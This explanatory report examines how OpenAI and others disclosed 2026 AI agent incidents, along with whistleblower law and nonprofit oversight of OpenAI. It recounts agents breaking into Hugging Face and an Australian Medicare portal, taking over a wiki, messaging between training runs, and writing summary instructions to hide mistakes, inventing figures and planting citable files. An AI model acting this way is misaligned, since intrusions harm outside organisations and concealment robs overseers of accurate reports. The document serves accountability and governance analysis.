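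The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI system. The company did not know whose model was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence pointing to Hugging Face. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably involved. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

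OpenAI therefore reported the incident quickly once it had made the connection. Most of the 55 days between the first sign and that connection came before the attack, so they reflect a missed chance to prevent it more than a delay in reporting it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

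The first statement was also incomplete. By 31 July OpenAI had disclosed that the incident affected more outside services than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). OpenAI first described the agents' messages on 5 August, at a security conference. The missed warnings became public only with the August report, 92 days after the internal team's observation. An outsider should therefore date the disclosure of each important fact separately, because a company can announce an incident promptly and still take months to disclose its mistakes.

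OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported. The public has to rely largely on OpenAI for the dates of the earlier warnings.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Australia's government learned of its incident much later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

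After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed billions of past test and training runs, and by 12 August its security team had recorded the Medicare break-in. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 24 September and complained about the delay.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days from the break-in to the email. It uses the American date for the break-in, 18 June, and the Australian date for the email. Using either country's dates for both events gives 83 days. The extra day hardly matters here, but it could decide whether a company met a 72-hour deadline.

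The email went to an inbox where members of the public can report security problems. It described a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified, and offered the agency a briefing. OpenAI prefers this kind of channel under its policy for reporting flaws in other organisations' systems. That policy suits a researcher who has found a flaw but not exploited it. OpenAI's agent had already used the vulnerability to get in, so the company needed to reach someone senior who could look for damage.

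The gaps in the table below are arithmetic from the dates above, using Australian dates for Medicare.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| First internal sign | About 26 May, before the attack | By 12 August |
| OpenAI's understanding | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Notice to the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| First public disclosure | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 24 September, by the Australian government |
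| What led OpenAI to the incident | A security alert, then evidence shared by the victim | A review after the Hugging Face attack |
| Start of event to understanding | 9 days | At most 54 days |
| Understanding to notice | Same day | At least 29 days |
| Start of event to first public disclosure | 5 days | 97 days |

In both cases the victim told the public before OpenAI did. Hugging Face had little choice about going first, since it did not know who had attacked it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had known about the incident for at least six weeks by the time the victim disclosed it.

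Other companies have been slow too. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April, so the earliest went unreported to the public for three to four months. The dates don't show how long Anthropic took to notice. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also disclosed incidents months after they happened. Those companies could have been slow to notice, or they could have noticed and kept quiet, and these problems call for different remedies.

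### When a delay is justified

Attribution takes time, and a company that names the wrong culprit or victim can do harm. This excuses OpenAI for not warning Hugging Face before 20 July that its models might be involved, but it doesn't excuse how OpenAI handled the earlier alarms.

An unfinished investigation is a weaker excuse for late disclosure. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had wanted to give the Australian agencies a detailed account once its work was complete, but admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A two-sentence notice in mid-August, labelled as provisional, would have let Services Australia start searching its own records.

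An unrepaired flaw justifies keeping an incident from the public, since other attackers could use the same weakness. But it makes telling the victim more urgent, because only the victim can repair it. Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its portal on 15 September, so OpenAI had a good reason not to publish the details before then. That reason does not justify the 29 days before the email. OpenAI had acted much faster in a related situation in July, when it took one day after finding the compromise to warn the maker of a program that OpenAI's agents had exploited.

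The least persuasive explanations concern a dormant German wiki that anyone could edit. Reuters reported on 4 September that OpenAI agents had taken it over in the spring, and that OpenAI officials had known about the takeover and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). It later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported (The Business Times, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*).

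The wiki belonged to someone else, and the same habit of using outside systems without permission could do more damage elsewhere, even though writing on an abandoned wiki is less serious than breaking into a company's servers. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that could have caused harm as incidents, along with those that did, so the wiki episode probably qualifies. OpenAI had reported similar behaviour before, but that doesn't help much, because people deciding how worried to be need to know when it happens again.

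### Whether the legal deadlines applied

OpenAI's public statement about Hugging Face came well within California's 15-day deadline and the EU Code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, counting from 20 July. But these deadlines apply to reports to officials, and California keeps those reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

The Medicare email came after 29 days, almost twice California's limit and nearly six times the Code's, though neither limit clearly applied. Nobody was hurt, so California's law would have covered the break-in only if the agent had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. New York's 72-hour rule was not yet in force. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project had already told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover OpenAI's earlier incidents, and he wanted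 legislators to expand them.

The EU Code is harder to dismiss. When OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode, it said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* responded that OpenAI had signed the Code, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI's signature does not settle whether the takeover of a dormant wiki was serious enough to require a report, or whether the Code covers a break-in at an Australian agency by a model that OpenAI used only internally.

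A company could meet every one of these deadlines without telling the victim anything. A legislator who wants victims to hear quickly would also need to require companies to notify them, with a deadline that starts when the company has good reason to suspect its model was involved rather than when it finishes investigating.

### OpenAI's six reports and its new process

On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models, along with a process for future cases. The earliest case dated from October 2025. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for several of them, and the delays below are calculated from those dates.

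| What the models did | Discovered | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| Added unrelated instructions to 27 summaries of their own work | 9 August | 38 |
| Wrote instructions in their summaries to hide mistakes from users | 9 July | 69 |
| Used an exposed access key without permission, then invented the figures they had failed to find | 25 May | 114 |
| Uploaded a file to the internet so that they could cite it as a source | 25 May | 114 |

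In another case, agents that could not open one another's files shared a workbook by putting it on the public internet. The remaining report was about agents that passed messages between separate training runs, the kind of communication that preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

Some of the reports are unusually informative because they include figures that let outsiders see whether a problem is growing. OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had found instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it checked during GPT-5.6 Sol's training, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. However, OpenAI cautioned that the reports as a whole describe individual cases and don't show how often its models misbehave.

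The six reports did not include the Medicare break-in. OpenAI had recorded it at least 35 days earlier and had emailed Services Australia six days before the reports came out. It may have held the case back to give the agency time to repair the portal, which would have been reasonable. But readers of the six reports could not tell that OpenAI had yet to disclose a more serious case.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out the new process, which is voluntary. Any employee can flag a possible incident. The safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days, and those that need a minor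 investigation within 12. It set no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those that may require notifying third parties.

OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the track with no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare incident probably would have too, since it involved a foreign government's systems. OpenAI has therefore promised speed for small incidents but can take as long as it likes over the ones outsiders most need to hear about. It could commit to publishing a short first notice by a fixed date and the full account later, since complex cases take longer to explain. For Hugging Face, it published a first notice within a day.

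Still, the new targets would make a large difference in ordinary cases. If OpenAI had applied the 12-day target from 26 May, when its team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, it would have had to publish by about 11 June, a month before the attack (arithmetic). A general description might not have helped Hugging Face defend itself, but people preparing the description might have told the incident managers what the agents were doing.

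OpenAI also used to wait until it had several cases to report together. It now says it will publish even when it has not fully fixed the behaviour. However, its own staff decide what to publish, and no outsider reviews the cases they reject. The company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

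To check whether OpenAI meets its targets, an outsider would need to know when an employee flagged each case and when it was published. If OpenAI counts time only from when investigators assign a case to a track, it could spend months deciding on the track and still meet its target.

### What official investigators have obtained

California's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed that the company had counted more than 80 losses of control during testing. That count shows how much the six September reports left out, but not how soon OpenAI noticed each case or whom it told. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories.

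Australia has produced the fullest record. The government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with help from its signals intelligence agency. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). On 23 November, at Senator Fatima Payman's request, the minister for government services released the emails and text messages that the chronology above is based on. The government also plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

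The documents embarrassed the government as well as OpenAI. Services Australia's security team took almost 36 hours to see the email, because it checked the inbox once a day. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear for nine days, and some government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the break-in before they were ready. According to Guardian reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny, the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the company offered to brief it.

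## Judging what employees are free to say

An AI company's internal messages are much harder to obtain than the Australian government's emails, so outsiders often learn what happened inside the company only when an employee tells them.

Employees know things that companies don't have to publish. A system card describes the tests a company ran, but only people who were there know which planned tests it shortened or dropped. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported, based on employees' accounts, that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

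Unpublished research is even harder for outsiders to notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish work on the risks of highly capable AI. He thought the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what it considered appropriate to publish.

Insiders can be wrong, most see only part of a company, and a dismissed employee may have a grievance. But insiders have influence that outsiders lack. Wiblin argues that companies fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to recruit and keep talented people.

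### What binds them

A confidentiality clause prohibits employees from revealing the company's information. A non-disparagement agreement, in which an employee promises not to criticise the company, goes further because it can forbid an opinion that reveals nothing secret. For example, someone who has signed one may not be able to say, "I left because I no longer trust the management," which a confidentiality clause alone would allow.

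A company can use money to enforce either promise. AI companies pay staff partly in equity, which "vests", or becomes the employee's own, over several years. But staff at a private company usually can't sell their equity without the company's cooperation, so it still has leverage over them after they leave. Current staff also risk dismissal. Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal.

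### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, obtained OpenAI's departure papers and described them in two articles in May 2024. Employees held their equity as units in a separate company, whose governing documents gave it wide powers to cancel a former employee's vested units or exclude the person from sales. When people left, OpenAI told them to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units, and it gave some of them only seven days. The release contained a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, and even disclosing that the promise existed would break it.

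Kokotajlo refused, risking equity that *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts at nearly $2 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the first article by writing that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in any document and that he had not known about it.

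Piper's second article reported that in April 2023 Altman had signed the equity company's papers, which included the passages on cancelling units. He may not have read those passages, but his signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who had signed some of the departure papers, said the team had noticed the problem about a month before the press did.

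OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their non-disparagement promises, unless the company had made the same promise to them. They were still bound by confidentiality. OpenAI says it never cancelled any units, but people who signed because of the threat still kept quiet. The silence of former staff before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they had nothing to criticise.

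Like OpenAI, Anthropic had used such terms. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses. He said Anthropic was removing them from its standard agreements and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

### The right-to-warn letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared involved no illegal act. They asked companies to accept four principles, which companies and legislators have since met only in part.

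| What the letter asked for | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no retaliation through vested equity | OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew the terms described above; no general American law forbids such agreements |
| A verifiably anonymous way to tell the board, regulators and an independent expert body | California requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, but not one to an independent body |
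| A culture of open criticism, including in public, that protects trade secrets | Disputed, especially at OpenAI |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | Not met in the United States; EU law gives limited protection |

The fourth demand is the hardest for companies to accept. An employee could misjudge how dangerous a document is, and nobody can recall it after publication. To limit this risk, the letter called for staff to publish only as a last resort and to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

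A few weeks later, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. An SEC rule bars anyone, including a private company, from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. According to The Washington Post, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected staff's right to make such disclosures.

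The complaint needed to show only that OpenAI's contracts obstructed reporting, not that its technology was dangerous. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so the public can't tell how far it pursued this one. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, also wrote to Altman about the agreements in 2024, according to Grassley's office.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report dangers even if nobody has broken a law. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent such a report, or retaliate against the employee who makes it, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The same protection applies to reports that the developer has violated the act. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their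 dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

But the act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover a contractor, or a programmer who happens to see a colleague skip a test. It also protects only reports made to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. An older California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking to officials or superiors.

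Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. These requirements make it harder for managers to keep a warning from the board, but they don't require the company to tell the public what the board learned.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers former staff and contractors too, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office has an anonymous reporting channel. The directive can protect someone who goes to the press, mainly if officials failed to act on an earlier report or the public faces an imminent danger. But it concerns breaches of EU law, so it gives little help to someone who reveals a danger that breaks no law. A researcher employed in San Francisco may also find it hard to rely on the directive,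 because European countries apply it through their own employment laws.

California protects employees who report some dangers that break no law, but not if they go to the press. The EU protects some disclosures to the press, but generally not when the danger is lawful. For example, an OpenAI employee who told Reuters about the German wiki that the company's agents took over could not have relied on California's SB 53, because Reuters is not on the act's list of permitted recipients and the takeover was probably far below its catastrophic threshold. These gaps in protection may explain why so many insiders speak to journalists anonymously, which makes their accounts harder to check.

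Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they would need to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. They could report security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The bill would protect reports to regulators, the Attorney General, law enforcement agencies and members of Congress, among others (US Congress, 2025).

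The bill would therefore protect more people and more kinds of warning than SB 53, but it still wouldn't protect disclosures to a newspaper. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to protect public disclosure if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. It also wants an explicit ban, modelled on the SEC's rule, on agreements that discourage reporting.

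Grassley tried to speed up the bill in late September by asking for the Senate's unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. The bill has sponsors from both parties, so Democratic control need not end its chances, but the sponsors would have to reintroduce it if it lapses.

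Company policies can promise more than the law requires. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff an anonymous way to report violations of the policy. It also said no non-disparagement clause would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly or revealing that the clause existed. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy after the 2024 dispute, and a year later the Future of Life Institute found no other company in its safety index that had published a full whistleblowing policy. A published policy lets outsiders see what the company has promised, but an employee may still have to convince the company itself that it broke the promise.

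### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. All three worked on safety and had argued that people must remain able to read a model's written reasoning. They worried that new designs would let models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni shared it with about two dozen colleagues and later wrote a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

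Korbak had meanwhile become OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, on which Greenblatt also worked. The two communicated through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m.

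The researchers described different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was told she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately.

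OpenAI said on 9 October that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they had described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that Wang's access to the email was not itself the problem, so the public still has no clear reason for Wang's dismissal.

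OpenAI had good reason to investigate a leak about the design of its models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* notes that police had recently arrested a man accused of bugging the company's meetings. Safety was another reason, because details of a powerful but opaque design could help start an industry-wide race to build models that people can't monitor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, feared such a race, though he called The Information's report "confused".

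A company also can't let each employee decide alone which secrets are safe to share. Disappearing messages make it harder to check what an employee sent, though Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Evidence that could have cleared the researchers may also have been lost when the messages were deleted.

The public doesn't know what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, whether any of it reached The Information, or whether their campaign for readable reasoning influenced the decision. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the newspaper's source. Wiblin thought the different reasons made the official justification look like a pretext. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since one investigation can find different violations by different people. Even if they did break a rule, the decision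 could still have been retaliation, because a company can enforce a rule against its critics and overlook the same conduct in others.

Balesni himself considered a less sinister explanation. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation" by people short of sleep after a difficult summer.

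Under SB 53, the researchers' warnings to senior managers could qualify for protection if they had reasonable cause to believe the new designs posed a specific catastrophic danger. Their conversations with METR or Redwood probably would not, because the act does not list outside evaluators among the permitted recipients. An employee who gives information to an evaluator the company invited may therefore have less protection than one who gives the same information to the Attorney General.

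OpenAI had faced similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. OpenAI disputes that these cases were retaliation, and it may have been right in some and wrong in others, so they don't prove a pattern. But Korbak says some of his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns.

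Clearer rules would protect both the company and its staff. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, it told its employees to share information with METR except for certain categories, such as model architectures, so they at least know what to withhold before they speak.

### Questions to ask of an agreement or policy

A former employee's agreement may differ from the company's current template, so an outsider should ask which version the person signed. Then:

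- **Does it forbid criticism, or only the disclosure of secrets?** A promise not to criticise should at least exempt safety concerns.
- **Can the employee reveal that the agreement exists?** If not, outsiders can't interpret the person's silence.
- **Can the company cancel vested equity or block its sale?** Check the equity plan as well as the departure papers, since OpenAI's powers were in both.
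- **Who is covered?** Look for contractors, former staff and people whose jobs are not officially about safety.
- **Which warnings count?** A policy limited to illegal acts leaves out many of the dangers that staff are most likely to notice first.
- **Who may receive them?** The list should include regulators and any evaluator the company has invited, with clear rules on permitted topics and messaging apps.
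- **What happens if managers ignore a warning?** Staff need a route to the board that doesn't pass through the people they are complaining about, and a stated point at which they may go outside.
- **Who decides whether the company retaliated?** Someone independent should be able to see the evidence, and the employee should receive the reasons for a dismissal in writing.

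## Testing nonprofit control at OpenAI

About a week after OpenAI dismissed them, the three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, appealed to people whose job is to oversee its managers. They addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, first to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) because it holds "oversight responsibility for safety". The SSC is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC.

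OpenAI's claim to differ from an ordinary company rests largely on its control by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. For that control to work, the Foundation has to know what the company is doing and be willing to overrule it. Most of what the public knows about whether it meets those conditions comes from tax filings, an agreement with two state attorneys general and a lawsuit.

### What the legal forms make public

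A US charity files a return called Form 990 with the tax authority every year, and anyone can ask to see it. The form covers the charity's mission, directors, income, assets, grants and highest salaries. A charity that controls an AI company doesn't have to explain on the form how it used that control.

The returns also appear late. OpenAI's form for 2024 came out in November 2025, according to Fortune, which described it as the last in which the company claimed tax-exempt status. The Foundation is still a nonprofit, however, and has filed again. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report of 1 December on the form for 2025. The form shows that eleven months before that report, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion of equity in the for-profit company and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares.

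Those rights are probably the warrant that the Foundation received in the 2025 restructuring. It entitles the Foundation to more shares if the value of the company's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) criticized OpenAI for not disclosing how many shares the warrant covered, so outsiders could not judge whether the charity had received a fair price. If the $26.8 billion is the warrant's estimated value, the public learned it from a compulsory form 13 months after the deal.

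Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, requires even less of a public benefit corporation (PBC). By default, a PBC there must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, and it does not have to show the statement to anyone else. Ebrahim (2026) overstates this requirement, as press accounts often do, by writing that a PBC must issue an annual benefit report to its shareholders and the public. OpenAI does owe the public a yearly report, but only because it promised one to the attorneys general.

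The public also cannot sue a Delaware PBC for neglecting its stated benefit. Only stockholders with a large enough stake, generally 2% of the shares, can sue over how the directors balanced the competing interests. At OpenAI, those are the Foundation and big investors such as Microsoft, and the investors have little reason to sue the company for putting profit ahead of its stated benefit.

According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general acts on behalf of the beneficiaries of its nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". People who think the OpenAI Foundation has failed them therefore usually have to persuade an attorney general to act.

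### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI consisted only of a nonprofit until 2019, when it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and any profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary and reserved the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

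Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the profit caps in force when it abolished them in 2025. Without those details, outsiders could not calculate how much the charity had stood to gain under the caps or how much it gave up when they were abolished.

The nonprofit used its control most boldly on 17 November 2023, when its directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. In their announcement, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. OpenAI later published a summary of a law firm's review, but not the full review. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety.

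Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the nonprofit's directors had full legal control of a company that did not tell them it was releasing its most important product. The directors' own secrecy probably hurt them too, because they gave staff, investors and the public no specific reason to take their side. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argues that OpenAI has clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least that month, whatever the nonprofit's formal powers.

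In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would pursue charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), from legal experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, objected that the charity's purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity rather than simply to build it, so a stronger business would not necessarily advance that purpose.

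The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, also pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In May 2025 it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI (2025) then told Bonta in a letter that the nonprofit had controlled the business since 2019, would continue to do so, and would also become a large shareholder with more money for its charitable work.

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says that the Foundation still controls the business and that both have the same mission. Not For Private Gain found the outcome much better than the 2024 proposal but worse than the previous structure. The nonprofit lost its management-level control, its claim to profits above the caps and its right to govern AGI. It kept the power to appoint the PBC's directors and to approve decisions on safety and security, and it received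 a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

OpenAI set out its promises in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), and Delaware Attorney General Jennings secured similar commitments. The table lists the terms that affect who has access to what information.

| Subject | What OpenAI promised | Who can see whether it complies |
|---|---|---|
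| Purpose of safety decisions | On safety and security, PBC directors consider only the mission and ignore stockholders' financial interests | The directors themselves |
| SSC's powers | A contract gives the SSC an effective approval right over the PBC's safety and security actions; it can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds | California's attorney general, who receives the contract and notice of material changes to the SSC's authority |
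| SSC's chair | Sits only on the nonprofit's board, may attend every PBC board meeting and receives the information its directors get | The chair |
| Access to research and staff | The PBC provides what the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge; the nonprofit's board decides if they disagree | Both boards |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least one director besides the chair serves only on the nonprofit's board | The public |
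| Notice and meetings | 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or of the PBC's mission; quarterly meetings with senior PBC staff | The attorneys general |
| Annual report | The PBC publishes its progress toward the mission at least once a year | The public |

The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish only the annual report and its Charter, which was already on its website. Under the other terms, information goes to the nonprofit or the attorneys general. This form of graded disclosure makes sense for details of unreleased models, but it leaves the public dependent on officials and directors who seldom say what they have learned.

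In September 2026, Not For Private Gain compared 20 of OpenAI's commitments with the public record and rated the company compliant on five. Four of these were easy to check: the company is still in California, the nonprofit still holds its controlling shares, the mission has not changed, and the Charter is still online. The fifth was the SSC's power over releases, which the group could confirm only because the committee's chair had testified in court. The group presumed compliance on another eight because nothing public suggested a breach. It rated three "potentially noncompliant" and the rest partly met or undecided.

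The group, which includes lawyers from the advocacy organisations Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had campaigned against the restructuring, so its table is more credible for presuming that OpenAI complied with eight commitments. Those presumptions still offer little reassurance, because OpenAI could have broken several of the commitments without leaving any public sign.

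### Whether the committee can stop a release

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the SSC. On 12 May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more information had in practice delayed other releases. He said the company had not resisted. His testimony is the best public evidence that the nonprofit's control has some effect on the business.

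The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI disclosed which models the committee delayed, when, for how long and why. Kolter's description would fit both a two-day delay to finish paperwork and a two-month delay over a serious danger. The committee received its authority in September 2024, before the restructuring. Without dates, outsiders can't tell whether any of the delays came after the restructuring, so the testimony does not show that the new agreement made a difference.

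Kolter's word "requested" also matters. The committee can require a delay, but his testimony does not show what would happen if the company refused a request and the committee had to insist. Managers may not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because it has never asked for a major sacrifice.

OpenAI could answer most of these questions without helping an attacker or a competitor. After each delayed release, it could publish a notice naming the type of risk and the change that resolved it. The notice would reveal little, because the product would already be on sale.

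A written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024 defines the committee's authority. It is also unpublished, and the memorandum quotes only part of it. The contract containing the approval right is not public either. Not For Private Gain points out that outsiders therefore do not know what OpenAI counts as a "safety and security" matter. It asks, for example, whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

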